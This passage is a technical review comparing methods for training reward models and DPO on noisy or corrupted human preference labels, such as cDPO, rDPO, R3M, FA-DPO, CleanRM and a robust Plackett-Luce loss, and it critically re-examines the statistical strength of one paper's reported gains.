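This theory also doesn't set the radius for a ranking label. The dataset-level radius can shrink as data grows because the observed mix of prompts gets closer to the true one. But more data doesn't make each annotator more careful, so there is no reason to shrink a label-level radius that represents the error rate.

### What each method can change

Dr. DPO and KLDPO both reweight pairs, but they change the weight of a suspicious pair in opposite directions. When labels are wrong, that direction matters as much as what can change. The table includes Wu, Qian and colleagues' robust Plackett-Luce loss for comparison.

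| Method | What can change | Effect on a label that strongly contradicts the model |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Plackett-Luce loss | The ranking of each list | Keeps nearly its full effect |
| Mandal and colleagues | The weight of each comparison | Gains weight if it has the highest loss in the batch |
| KLDPO | The weight of each comparison | Gains weight exponentially with its loss |
| WDPO | The prompts, responses and labels, at a cost that grows with the change | Keeps its weight but adds most to the gradient penalty |
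| DRO-REBEL | The same as WDPO or KLDPO, or the weights within a chi-squared ball | No direct effect, but large errors against the reward model's scores gain influence |
| DPO-PRO | The preference probability for each pair | No change for a single label; a stronger push if q is between 0 and 1 |
| Dr. DPO | The weight of each comparison, in the favourable direction | Loses weight exponentially with its loss |

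## How does guarding against the worst case compare with modelling the noise?

A developer who uses the robust Plackett-Luce loss chooses a radius and assumes nothing about which labels are wrong or why. Modelling the noise requires assumptions about how errors get into the labels. The developer estimates how common the errors are and fits the scores to the preferences that people would have recorded without them. An accurate noise model can recover true score gaps that the robust loss would shrink, but an inaccurate one can leave the scores further from the truth than ordinary training does.

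### One flip rate for every pair

In the simplest noise model, every comparison has the same probability ε of having its label flipped. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes a noise-tolerant loss for pairs, cites studies that found noise levels of 20% to 40%, so 20% is a realistic example. Let g be the recorded winner's score minus the loser's, and let L(g) = log(1 + exp(−g)) be the nominal loss. If the label were flipped, the loss would be L(−g).

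Mitchell proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. It is label smoothing for preferences:

cDPO loss = (1 − ε) × L(g) + ε × L(−g)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that this loss is biased, because its average over random flips doesn't equal the loss on the correct labels. Their alternative, robust DPO (rDPO), subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

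rDPO loss = ((1 − ε) × L(g) − ε × L(−g)) / (1 − 2ε)

The table gives both losses for ε = 0.2 and shows how strongly each pushes towards the recorded order in one training step. It includes the two-response version of the robust Plackett-Luce loss for comparison.

| | Loss, model agrees (g = 1) | Push | Loss, model disagrees (g = −1) | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.31 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
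| cDPO | 0.51 | 0.07 | 1.11 | 0.53 |
| rDPO | −0.02 | 0.60 | 1.65 | 1.06 |
| Robust loss, ρ = 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

Suppose A really is the preferred response and the model scores it 1 higher than B. The label is right 80% of the time, which gives an rDPO loss of −0.02, and wrong 20% of the time, which gives a loss of 1.65. The average loss is 0.31, the same as the nominal loss on the correct label. The pushes also average to the clean value of 0.27, because the stronger push from correct labels offsets the push from flipped ones.

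cDPO does something different. It weakens every label, so it matches the robust loss when the model agrees with the label and also softens a label that contradicts the model. If the true gap is 1 and the flip rate is 20%, unlimited data would lead ordinary training to a gap of 0.57, cDPO to 0.34 and the robust loss to 0.04. rDPO would recover the full gap of 1. cDPO at least keeps the majority's order at any rate below 50%, whereas the robust loss turns a narrow majority into a tie.

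The correction in rDPO makes the estimates less precise. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound for policies with linear scores that grows with 1 / (1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 20%, matching the bound for clean labels takes 2.8 times as much data, and at 40% it takes 25 times as much.

Another problem is that the rDPO push on a single label never falls below ε / (1 − 2ε), or 0.33 in the example, so the loss on that comparison keeps falling however wide the gap becomes. Only contradictory labels on similar comparisons can limit the gap. A network large enough to memorise each label separately would get no protection from rDPO, while cDPO would stop the gap from growing past 1.39.

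A wrong flip rate harms rDPO more than cDPO. If annotators flip 10% of labels and the developer assumes 20%, rDPO turns a true gap of 1 into 1.44. For a true gap of 4, about 89% of the labels favour the better response, but an assumed flip rate of 20% allows for at most 80%. No finite gap fits these labels, so training keeps pushing the scores further apart. Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known flip rate in their theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice.

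Chowdhury and colleagues report that rDPO withstood added noise better than DPO and cDPO on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The cDPO and rDPO losses also work for explicit reward models. Chowdhury and colleagues note that Wang and others had already trained one with the cDPO loss, and that it outperformed standard RLHF on noisy data.

### Rankings from workers of unequal reliability

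Rankings have no single equivalent of a flip rate, because a ranking of four responses can be wrong in 23 ways. *Robust Plackett-Luce Model for K-Ary Crowdsourced Preferences* (Han, Pan and Tsang, 2018) groups errors by Kendall-tau distance, the number of pairs that two rankings order differently. Four responses have 24 possible rankings but only seven possible distances, from 0 to 6. The paper's model, ROPAL, adds a denoising vector for each crowd worker to the Plackett-Luce model. The vector describes how likely the worker's reported ranking is to need correcting, and ROPAL infers the vectors and the item scores together.

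A simplified version shows why the worker's identity matters. Suppose responses A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0, as before, and a worker reports the ranking C, A, B. The Plackett-Luce model gives that ranking a 6.6% chance. Suppose also that a careful worker reports their real ranking 97% of the time and a careless one 70% of the time, with the remaining probability split equally between distances 1, 2 and 3 from it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that C, A, B is the worker's real ranking is 92% for the careful worker but only 44% for the careless one, and there is a 23% chance that the careless worker's real ranking is A, B, C. The same label should therefore move the scores much less when it comes from the careless worker.

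The robust Plackett-Luce loss can't distinguish reliable workers from unreliable ones, because it applies the same radius to every worker. A developer could give each worker a different radius, but would first have to estimate each worker's reliability, as ROPAL does.

Han and colleagues report that ROPAL substantially improves robustness and the detection of noisy workers, on both simulated and real rankings. But ROPAL aggregates rankings by estimating a score for each item in a fixed collection, while a reward model has to score responses that nobody has ranked. A developer could replace the item scores with a network's output, but would then have to modify ROPAL's quick updates.

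The model also needs enough rankings from each worker, because a worker's vector can overfit when there are only a few. COUPLE, a related model in *Stagewise Learning for Noisy K-Ary Preferences* (Pan, 2018), has the same requirement because it estimates an uncertainty vector for each worker. A worker's motive can't be inferred from a reliability estimate, because a conscientious worker with unusual tastes may disagree with the consensus as often as a careless one.

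*Fast and Robust Rank Aggregation against Model Misspecification* (2019) introduces CoarsenRank, which fits the Plackett-Luce model to a neighbourhood of the recorded rankings rather than to the rankings themselves, without worker-level estimates. This places the method between noise modelling and distributional robustness. The paper reports consistent improvements over baseline methods on four real datasets, again for aggregation rather than for reward models.

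### An outlier term for each comparison

When annotators get a few comparisons badly wrong, an average flip rate describes the errors poorly. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give every comparison its own outlier term, δ. Their method, R3M, sets the probability of the recorded winner to the logistic function of g + δ and minimises

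log(1 + exp(−(g + δ))) + λ × |δ|

The penalty λ, between 0 and 1, keeps most outlier terms at zero. For a given score gap, the best value is

δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − g, 0)

With λ = 0.2, the threshold log(1/λ − 1) is 1.39. A label that the model supports by a gap of 2 gets no outlier term, and its push stays at 0.12. A label that the model contradicts by a gap of 2 gets a term of 3.39, which cuts its push from 0.88 to 0.2. Substituting the formula back into the loss shows that **the push equals λ wherever the outlier term is positive**. R3M therefore caps the influence of each label, while the robust Plackett-Luce loss leaves a contradictory label at full strength.

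The cap works well for gross mistakes but badly for real disagreement. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer A and 45% prefer B. Ordinary training gives a reward gap of 0.20. If the model can set the gap freely, R3M with λ = 0.2 gives 1.63, because it caps the influence of the minority's labels while the majority's labels keep widening the gap until it passes the threshold. At λ = 0.5 the gap is 0.37. A low penalty therefore turns near-ties into confident preferences, whereas the robust loss has the opposite effect.

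Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned reward can be as accurate as one learned from clean data if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. However, the theorem sets the penalty so high that every estimated outlier term is zero. (It uses λ = 1/n on an averaged loss, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula above.) The result therefore describes ordinary training with a few bad labels and doesn't show that outlier terms help.

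The case for R3M has to rest on experiments. In three simulated robot-control tasks, the researchers trained explicit reward models on labels with three kinds of error: random mistakes that were more common on close comparisons, short-sighted judgements that gave more weight to recent events, and reversals of the clearest comparisons. R3M beat ordinary training in 26 of the 27 settings. On the Hopper task with the most random noise, it reached 65% of the return that the true reward would have produced, compared with 36% for ordinary training. But both methods failed when the clearest quarter or so of the comparisons were reversed. R3M then reached 16% to 26% of the true-reward return, and ordinary training reached 8% to 21%.

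The language experiments applied R3M to DPO with Llama 2 7B, without adding noise. Claude 3 Sonnet preferred the R3M model's dialogue answers to the starting model's 64.1% of the time, compared with 59.9% for DPO. For summaries, the figures were 62.1% and 57.7%. With 800 test prompts per task, differences of about four points are encouraging but could be partly due to chance. A simpler method trained DPO once, removed the comparisons with small or negative learned gaps, and trained again. It did slightly better than R3M on summaries (62.6%) and much worse on dialogue (55.1%), and it required twice as much training.

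R3M gave positive outlier terms to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons. Cleanlab flagged 39% of samples in the Anthropic data those comparisons came from, but the two figures measure different things. R3M counts a comparison as an outlier whenever its gap falls below the threshold, so the 1.2% depends on λ as well as on the data.

### Flip rates that vary from example to example

Xu and colleagues turn their flip model, which has a separate rate for each pair, into a loss called FA-DPO, the negative logarithm of the recorded label's probability:

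−log((1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p))

where p is the model's probability for the recorded winner. With unlimited data and correct flip rates, this recovers the true gaps, as rDPO does, but it treats individual labels differently. At ε = 0.2, a label that the model contradicts by a gap of 1 has a push of 0.33, against 1.06 under rDPO. At a contradictory gap of 4 the push is only 0.05. If the estimated rate is exactly 50%, the label has no effect, and above 50% training pushes the scores towards the opposite order.

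The flip rates are hard to estimate. If 64% of labels favour A, the data fit a reward gap of 0.57 with no flips, a gap of 1 with 20% flips, or a gap of 1.7 with 30% flips. Collecting more labels on the same pair would not show which is right. Xu and colleagues estimate the flip rates from features of the pair, such as response length, using a logistic regression trained in alternation with the language model. Their proof that the flip estimates converge assumes that the preference model is already accurate. The order of training also matters. In one comparison with 20% flips, training the flip model first raised accuracy from 85.0% to 98.6%.

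The main test simulated label noise with a randomly initialised logistic model, which computed a flip probability for each pair. The researchers reversed every pair whose probability exceeded 0.8. They then trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback and measured how often its implicit scores ordered unaltered test pairs correctly.

| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO | FA-DPO |
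|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 58.9% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 54.1% | 70.8% |

FA-DPO was about as accurate with 40% of labels flipped as with 20%, which suggests that it had learned the rule behind the flips and was reversing them. The test made this unusually easy because the flips followed a nearly fixed pattern and FA-DPO's flip model belonged to the same family as the model that produced them, although the researchers limited it to features based on length. Human errors may be much harder to predict. The gain in generated text was also smaller. With 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO's win rate against its starting model was 69.8%, compared with 67.1% for cDPO and 64.4% for DPO.

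rDPO did worse than a coin flip at 40%. Its minimum push at that rate is 2, twice the largest push that DPO can produce, so overfitting to single labels may explain the result. The flips also broke its assumption of a constant rate. cDPO, with the same assumption, lost less.

#### Dropping labels that don't fit their neighbours

The May 2026 work on optimal transport by Pan and colleagues drops suspicious labels without estimating a flip rate for each. Their method, SelectiveRM, works on single responses labelled good or bad. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to match two collections, and here it matches the labelled responses with the reward model's predictions. The cost of a match is

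squared distance between the two responses' embeddings + loss between the label and the prediction

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's content. A label is easy to match if the model gives similar responses a similar rating. SelectiveRM matches only a share κ of the labels, so the labels hardest to match don't affect the update. The best κ in the experiments was roughly one minus the noise rate.

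Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM depends on clean labels being more consistent with their neighbours than noisy ones. Suppose a dataset has ten similar answers to a medical question, nine labelled "good" and one labelled "bad". SelectiveRM is right to drop the "bad" label if it is a mistake, but if that answer gives a dangerous dose, the method may discard the most useful label in the group.

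SelectiveRM was tested on three datasets with flipped training labels and measured by R² on unaltered test labels, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. It raised R² from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer, from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Most of the gain came from dropping labels, since R² on HelpSteer was still 0.279 without embeddings in the matching cost. The embeddings came from an existing reward model, so the small network trained on top of them may have started with information about preferences that a new reward model wouldn't have.

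#### Learning the error rates from a few trusted labels

CleanRM, which Pan and colleagues published in October 2026, uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate the errors in the rest. For each response, a network predicts the chance μ that a good response gets a bad label and the chance ν that a bad response gets a good one. The method then converts each label r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, into

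(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

If μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.3, a good label becomes 1.17 and a bad label becomes −0.5. A response that is truly good gets a good label 90% of the time, so its converted labels average 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, which is the correct value.

CleanRM again uses optimal transport, adjusting μ and ν until the converted labels match the trusted ones on similar responses. It then trains the reward model with a corrected loss that has the same structure as rDPO's but uses two error rates for each example.

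In their experiments, Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped others at rates that depended on a separate reward model's prediction for each response. The table gives R² on clean test labels. TrainRef, the strongest competing method, also uses the clean training labels.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
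| CleanRM with one flip rate for all | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

On HelpSteer, correcting with a single flip rate brings slightly more than half of the improvement, and letting the rates vary brings the rest. Using the same estimated rates in a loss that models the noisy label, as FA-DPO does, lowered R² on HelpSteer to 0.232. Qwen3-8B also gave safer answers after reinforcement learning with CleanRM, with a HarmBench safety score of 0.794, compared with 0.665 with an uncorrected reward model.

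The trusted labels came from the same source as the test labels, so they were correct by construction. In practice, experts have to supply them, and 5% of a dataset of 100,000 responses means 5,000 careful judgements. The benefit in the experiments levelled off at about 60% of the trusted set, or 3% of the training data. If the experts share a taste for long answers, CleanRM will treat other people's preference for short ones as an error and correct it. For the reply that offers sympathy instead of practical help, someone has to decide which preference is true before the method can estimate how often annotators depart from it.

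### Ties and soft labels

Some of the noise in rankings comes from making people choose between responses that they consider equal. An annotation form with a "tie" option avoids these forced choices, and two older extensions of the Bradley-Terry model can use the answers. Rao and Kupper proposed one in 1967, in which a response wins only by clearing a threshold η:

P(A wins) = logistic(g − η), P(B wins) = logistic(−g − η)

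where g is A's score minus B's. The remaining probability goes to a tie. In Davidson's model of 1970, the three outcomes have weights

exp(s(A)), exp(s(B)) and ν × exp((s(A) + s(B)) / 2)

and each outcome's probability is its share of the total. (This ν sets how common ties are and has nothing to do with CleanRM's error rate.) With η = 0.69 and ν = 1, both models give two equal responses a one-in-three chance of a tie. At a gap of 2, the chance drops to 15% under Rao and Kupper's model and 24% under Davidson's.

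To train a reward model this way, a developer puts the network's scores into either formula and learns η or ν along with them. A tie label pulls the two scores together, whereas a forced choice always raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's. Davidson's version also extends to the Plackett-Luce model. At each stage, a person may pick a group of tied responses, whose weight is a constant times the geometric mean of the exponentials of their scores. If at most two responses can tie in the list with scores 2, 1 and 0, and the constant is 1, A and B tie for first place with probability 22%.

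Tie models can't recover ties that nobody recorded. If the annotation form forced annotators to pick a winner, the best-fitting η is zero and Rao and Kupper's model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Tie models also don't protect against a wrongly recorded winner, and annotators who click "tie" to save effort will bring the scores of good and bad responses closer together.

Soft labels record how divided people are. If a share q of annotators prefer A, the loss is

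q × L(g) + (1 − q) × L(−g)

where L is the nominal loss and g is again A's score minus B's. This has the form of cDPO with a separate rate for each pair, and it is lowest at the gap that matches the vote, such as 0.41 for q = 0.6. Small panels give rough estimates of q. Three annotators drawn from a population split 60 to 40 will agree unanimously 28% of the time, and the majority will pick the less popular response 35% of the time. An AI judge can supply a probability instead, but its biases then enter every label.

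Google DeepMind argues in a presentation that cDPO with soft labels models preferences well but doesn't always improve the text that a language model writes. It proposes a weighted geometric average of the two responses' likelihoods, which in effect multiplies the score gap by 2q − 1 inside the ordinary loss. An even split has no effect on training, but a 60% majority keeps pushing the scores weakly apart at any gap, while the loss above stops at a gap of 0.41. For an explicit reward model whose gaps should reflect how strongly people agree, the ordinary soft-label loss seems the better choice. DPO-PRO starts from the same q and guards against the worst case within a ball around it, so modelling the noise and guarding against the worst case can be combined.

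### What each approach has to know

| Approach | What the developer supplies | What goes wrong if it is inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO | A flip rate | Score gaps become too small or stay distorted by flips |
| rDPO | A flip rate | Too high a rate stretches the gaps, sometimes without limit |
| ROPAL | Worker identities and many rankings from each | Unusual tastes look like carelessness |
| R3M | A penalty on outlier terms | Too low a penalty turns near-ties into confident preferences |
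| FA-DPO | Features that predict mistakes | Training reverses correct labels |
| SelectiveRM | The share of labels to keep, and good embeddings | Rare but correct labels drop out |
| CleanRM | Trusted labels | The trusted labellers' biases spread to the whole dataset |
| Tie models | Recorded ties | Careless ties pull different responses together |
| Soft labels | Several judgements per pair, or a judge's probability | The judge's bias or a small panel's luck becomes the target |
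| Robust Plackett-Luce loss | A radius | Too large a radius erases real differences |

If the radius is too large, the robust loss discards information, whereas several of the noise models can add false information by reversing a correct label or exaggerating a preference. The robust loss is therefore the more cautious choice for a developer who knows little about the annotators. But it doesn't help when most of the labels are wrong, an error that FA-DPO or CleanRM could correct if their assumptions hold. Relying on a radius alone would also ignore useful evidence if the developer has worker identities, recorded ties or a few thousand trusted labels.

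No experiment on these noise models includes the robust Plackett-Luce loss. Most of the work is older than the loss, which dates from July 2026. CleanRM is newer, but it learns from labels on single responses, and Pan and colleagues leave pairs and rankings for future work. The published scores can't replace a direct test either, because FA-DPO's scores measure how often a model orders pairs correctly, CleanRM's measure how well a model predicts ratings, and each method was tested on a different kind of noise. A fair comparison would train the same explicit reward model on the same rankings with each method, test random flips, predictable biases and near-ties separately, and give every method the same number of trusted labels for tuning.

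## Does the robust Plackett-Luce loss help when rankings are corrupted?

Wu and colleagues' own experiments seem to be the only direct tests of the loss so far. With a radius of 0.05 on each ranking label, it beat the nominal PL loss in every offline test with corrupted rankings, but most of the gains are too small to distinguish from chance. With a radius of 0.10, it did worse than the nominal loss more often than it did better.

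### The offline experiment

Wu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, on lists of four UltraFeedback responses that GPT-4 had scored. They corrupted 40% or 100% of the training rankings, by swapping near-tied responses or by placing a false winner first (top-rank corruption), and left the test rankings clean. The table gives the average Kendall's tau between each trained model's rankings and the test rankings.

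The pairwise baselines are DPO, KLDPO and TV-DR-DPO, which applies Mandal and colleagues' reweighting of comparisons to DPO. The TV-DR-DPO radius applies to the dataset, while the radii in the last two columns apply to each ranking label.

| Model and training rankings | DPO | TV-DR-DPO, ρ = 0.10 | KLDPO, τ = 1 | Nominal PL | Robust PL, ρ = 0.05 | Robust PL, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
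| 0.6B, clean | 0.298 | 0.282 | 0.277 | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.284 |
| 0.6B, near-tie 40% | 0.266 | 0.270 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.264 |
| 0.6B, near-tie 100% | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.246 | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.246 |
| 0.6B, top-rank 40% | 0.244 | 0.229 | 0.263 | 0.243 | 0.251 | 0.236 |
| 0.6B, top-rank 100% | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| 8B, clean | 0.316 | 0.338 | 0.331 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
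| 8B, near-tie 40% | 0.291 | 0.319 | 0.318 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| 8B, near-tie 100% | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| 8B, top-rank 40% | 0.302 | 0.282 | 0.296 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| 8B, top-rank 100% | 0.039 | −0.056 | −0.016 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

The largest gains came when every training list had a false winner. For the 8B model, a radius of 0.05 raised tau from 0.103 to 0.146, so 57% of pairs were in the right order instead of 55%. With clean labels, the same radius lowered tau from 0.362 to 0.347. At 40% noise, which is still high but more realistic, the gains were only 0.006 to 0.008. A radius of 0.10 did worse than the nominal loss in nine of the ten rows.

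Even at its largest, the gain from the robust loss was small compared with the damage from corruption. With a false winner in every list, the 8B model's tau fell by 0.259 under the nominal loss, and the robust loss recovered about a sixth of that drop. The nominal result is roughly what one would expect if the model learned the corrupted orders as well as it had learned the clean ones. If the promoted response is equally likely to be the second, third or fourth, the corrupted rankings have an average tau of 0.33 with the clean ones, so such a model would score about 0.33 × 0.36, or 0.12.

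Near-tie corruption did much less harm. Swapping the closest pair in every list lowered both models' scores by about 0.04 under the nominal loss. Some of these swaps may not be errors, because four responses graded from 1 to 10 will sometimes tie, and either order is then correct.

### Full rankings or robustness?

The robust PL loss uses the whole ranking, so comparing it with pairwise methods does not isolate the effect of label-level robustness. With false winners in every list, the 8B model scored −0.056 with TV-DR-DPO and 0.146 with the robust PL loss. The nominal PL loss reached 0.103, so nearly four-fifths of that difference arises without label-level robustness. Using full rankings raised the score by 0.064 over DPO's 0.039, and making the PL loss robust added another 0.043.

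Full rankings help here because a false winner leaves the other three responses in the correct order. DPO trains on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, and if the chosen response is always the top-ranked one, it is wrong whenever the list has a false winner. Full rankings helped the smaller model less. Its best result on clean labels came from DPO, and the nominal PL loss clearly beat DPO only when every list had a false winner.

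Some of the 8B model's advantage on clean labels may come from seeing more responses rather than from the PL formula. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) ranked five responses per prompt and compared PL training with DPO on the pairs within each ranking, for the same number of training steps. They measured rank agreement with Spearman's correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1. PL training raised it from 0.100 to 0.113 for a 0.5B model, from 0.042 to 0.047 for a 1.5B model and from 0.448 to 0.453 for a 7B model. The 1.5B gain is about the size of its standard error. The 8B model's clean-label gain in Wu and colleagues' experiment was larger, at 0.046 on Kendall's tau, even though tau is usually smaller than Spearman's correlation for the same rankings.

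In the pairwise results, TV-DR-DPO scored below ordinary DPO in all four top-rank conditions, which is consistent with the earlier argument that dataset-level robustness amplifies wrong labels. KLDPO scored below DPO in three of them and above it in one. Neither method was a natural choice for this test, since Xu, Vemuri and colleagues designed KLDPO for preferences that vary between regions and groups or change over time.

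### Qwen2.5 and RewardBench

Wu and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with two models from the older Qwen2.5 family, again measuring Kendall's tau.

| Model and training rankings | DPO | Nominal PL | Robust PL, ρ = 0.05 | Robust PL, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, clean | 0.239 | 0.251 | 0.249 | 0.251 |
| 0.5B, near-tie 40% | 0.206 | 0.225 | 0.266 | 0.235 |
| 0.5B, near-tie 100% | 0.209 | 0.236 | 0.251 | 0.224 |
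| 0.5B, top-rank 40% | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.232 | 0.219 |
| 0.5B, top-rank 100% | −0.016 | 0.051 | 0.082 | 0.079 |
| 7B, clean | 0.333 | 0.390 | 0.380 | 0.376 |
| 7B, near-tie 40% | 0.365 | 0.368 | 0.370 | 0.370 |
| 7B, top-rank 40% | 0.138 | 0.341 | 0.356 | 0.338 |

Across all four models, the robust loss with a radius of 0.05 beat the nominal PL loss in all 14 corrupted conditions but did worse in all four clean ones. The average gain under corruption was 0.018, or nine more correctly ordered pairs in every thousand, and the average drop on clean labels was 0.010. With a radius of 0.10, the robust loss beat the nominal loss in only five of the 14 corrupted conditions.

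Full rankings again made a large difference for the 7B model. With 40% false winners, tau was 0.138 with DPO and 0.341 with the nominal PL loss, and making the PL loss robust added only another 0.015.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the robust loss harms models trained on clean labels, using RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores the better of two responses higher. For Qwen3-0.6B, the average score over four categories was 61.1% with DPO, 61.2% with the nominal PL loss and 62.6% with the robust loss at a radius of 0.05. The corresponding averages for Qwen3-8B were 60.9%, 62.0% and 61.96%. The robust 8B model scored higher than the nominal one on safety (58.2% against 56.9%) but lower on difficult chat questions (43.0% against 45.0%).

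These scores show no sign of serious damage, but they are a weak test. Random guessing would score 50%, and every model scored below that on difficult chat questions. The 8B models also did much worse than the 0.6B models on reasoning (51.5% to 53.6%, compared with 68.6% to 72.7%), which is hard to explain by the training loss. Wu and colleagues report no RewardBench results for models trained on corrupted rankings, which would have been more informative.

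### The online experiment

The online experiment adds no artificial errors to the rankings. During training, the language model writes two or four responses to each prompt, and a fixed reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, ranks them, so any errors in the rankings come from that model. With two responses and a radius of zero, this is an existing method called SAIL.

Each cell in the table gives two percentages. The first is how often Eurus preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. The second is how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's chosen answer.

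| Model and list size | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, two responses | 61.7 / 7.8 | 62.9 / 10.2 | 56.2 / 7.1 | – |
| 0.6B, four responses | 61.7 / 5.9 | 64.1 / 10.5 | 61.7 / 9.4 | – |
| 8B, two responses | 67.2 / 25.0 | 66.0 / 25.0 | 69.5 / 27.7 | – |
| 8B, four responses | 65.6 / 23.8 | 65.2 / 24.2 | 71.9 / 28.9 | 68.4 / 25.8 |

The best radius was 0.02 for the small model and 0.05 for the large one, and the wrong choice could remove the benefit. With two responses, a radius of 0.05 made the small model worse than the nominal loss on both measures. A radius of 0.02 made the large model slightly worse according to Eurus at both list sizes, and had little or no effect on GPT-4's judgments. The best radius also depended on the measure. For the 8B model with four responses, a radius of 0.10 gave the closest agreement with Eurus's rankings (a tau of 0.265,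 against 0.243 at a radius of 0.05), but GPT-4 rated the answers from the 0.05 radius higher.

GPT-4's verdicts matter more here than Eurus's because Eurus also supplied the training rankings, so a model can learn to score well with it without writing better answers. The GPT-4 gains come from few prompts, probably about 256, since nearly all the percentages are multiples of 1/256. If so, with four responses, moving from a radius of zero to the best radius raised the small model's wins from 15 to 27 and the large model's from 61 to 74. If the two sets of verdicts were independent, these gains would be 1.9 and 1.3 standard errors. Both figures are also biased upward because they use the radius that turned out best.

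Wu and colleagues conclude that robustness makes longer lists more reliable. The gain from robustness was indeed larger with four responses than with two, by about six wins for each model. But that is mainly because the nominal loss did worse with four. At the best radius, the small model had 27 wins with four responses and 26 with two, and the large model had 74 and 71. **The longer lists therefore added almost nothing once the loss was robust.**

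The experiment also can't show that the loss protected the models from Eurus's ranking errors, because nobody knows which rankings were wrong. Smaller score gaps keep a model closer to its starting point, and this alone can improve online training.

### Could the offline gains be chance?

Wu and colleagues report no error bars for either experiment. For the smaller models, most of the offline accuracy figures are multiples of 1/300, which suggests about 300 test prompts. With only four responses per list, tau varies widely between prompts. Its standard deviation is 0.49 for unrelated rankings and probably similar for these models, so the standard error of an average over 300 prompts is about 0.028.

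When two models answer the same prompts, some of this variation cancels. How much depends on the correlation between their scores on individual prompts, which Wu and colleagues don't report. The 95% margin for a difference would be ±0.056 at a correlation of 0.5 and ±0.035 at 0.8. If the 8B test set was the same size, the 8B model's gain of 0.043 with false winners in every list would be significant at a correlation of 0.8 but not at 0.5. Gains of 0.008 would be significant only if the correlation were about 0.99 or higher. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.015 would require roughly 8,400 test prompts at a correlation of 0.5 and 3,300 at 0.8.

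Training also adds randomness, because a new run with the same settings can shuffle the data differently. Wu and colleagues report two different results for each of six offline settings. Qwen3-0.6B with clean labels and a radius of 0.10 has a tau of 0.284 in one table and 0.261 in another. That gap of 0.023 is larger than 10 of the 14 gains on corrupted rankings. For the other five settings, the two results differ by 0.003 to 0.013. If these are repeat runs evaluated in the same way, chance alone would typically change the difference between two methods by about 0.012.

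Haldar and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds, and their results suggest similar variation for small models. Their standard errors imply that two PL runs would typically differ by 0.011 in tau for a 1.5B model, but by only 0.001 for a 7B model. Training randomness may therefore matter less for Wu and colleagues' larger models, although the training data and settings differed. A small DPO pilot in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that a single seed can be misleading. The difference in judge scores between two ways of choosing training prompts was 0.035 with one seed, 0.033 with another and 0.002 with a third.

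Some of Wu and colleagues' models scored higher with corrupted labels than with clean ones, which is hard to explain except by chance or a change of test set. DPO on Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.365 with near-tie corruption and 0.333 with clean labels. The robust loss with a radius of 0.05 scored 0.266 on Qwen2.5-0.5B with 40% near-tie corruption and 0.249 with clean labels. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the clean scores are multiples of 1/500 and the corrupted scores are multiples of 1/300, so Wu and colleagues probably used different test sets.

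The robust loss won in all 14 corrupted conditions, which is stronger evidence than any single gain. If the loss made no difference and the conditions were independent, this would happen about once in 16,000 tries. The conditions aren't independent because they share training data and test prompts, but a test set that happened to favour the robust loss should also have favoured it with clean labels, where it lost every time. A radius of 0.05 therefore probably gives a small real benefit under these corruptions.

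The results for the larger radius weaken even this interpretation. When every list had a false winner, both Qwen3 models did slightly or clearly worse with a radius of 0.10 than with the non-robust loss. If a worst-case ranking protects against false winners, doubling its weight shouldn't usually remove the benefit. The useful range may be narrow, or some of the success at 0.05 may be luck.

### Missing comparisons

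Any regulariser that stops a network from fitting its labels too closely might give similar gains. Wu and colleagues don't compare the robust loss with mixing in a random ranking, training for fewer steps or using a larger β in DPO, so the gains could come from mild regularisation in general as easily as from the worst-case ranking. They mention cDPO and rDPO, which target flipped labels, but don't test either. They also don't test Dr. DPO, which reduces the weight of suspicious pairs.

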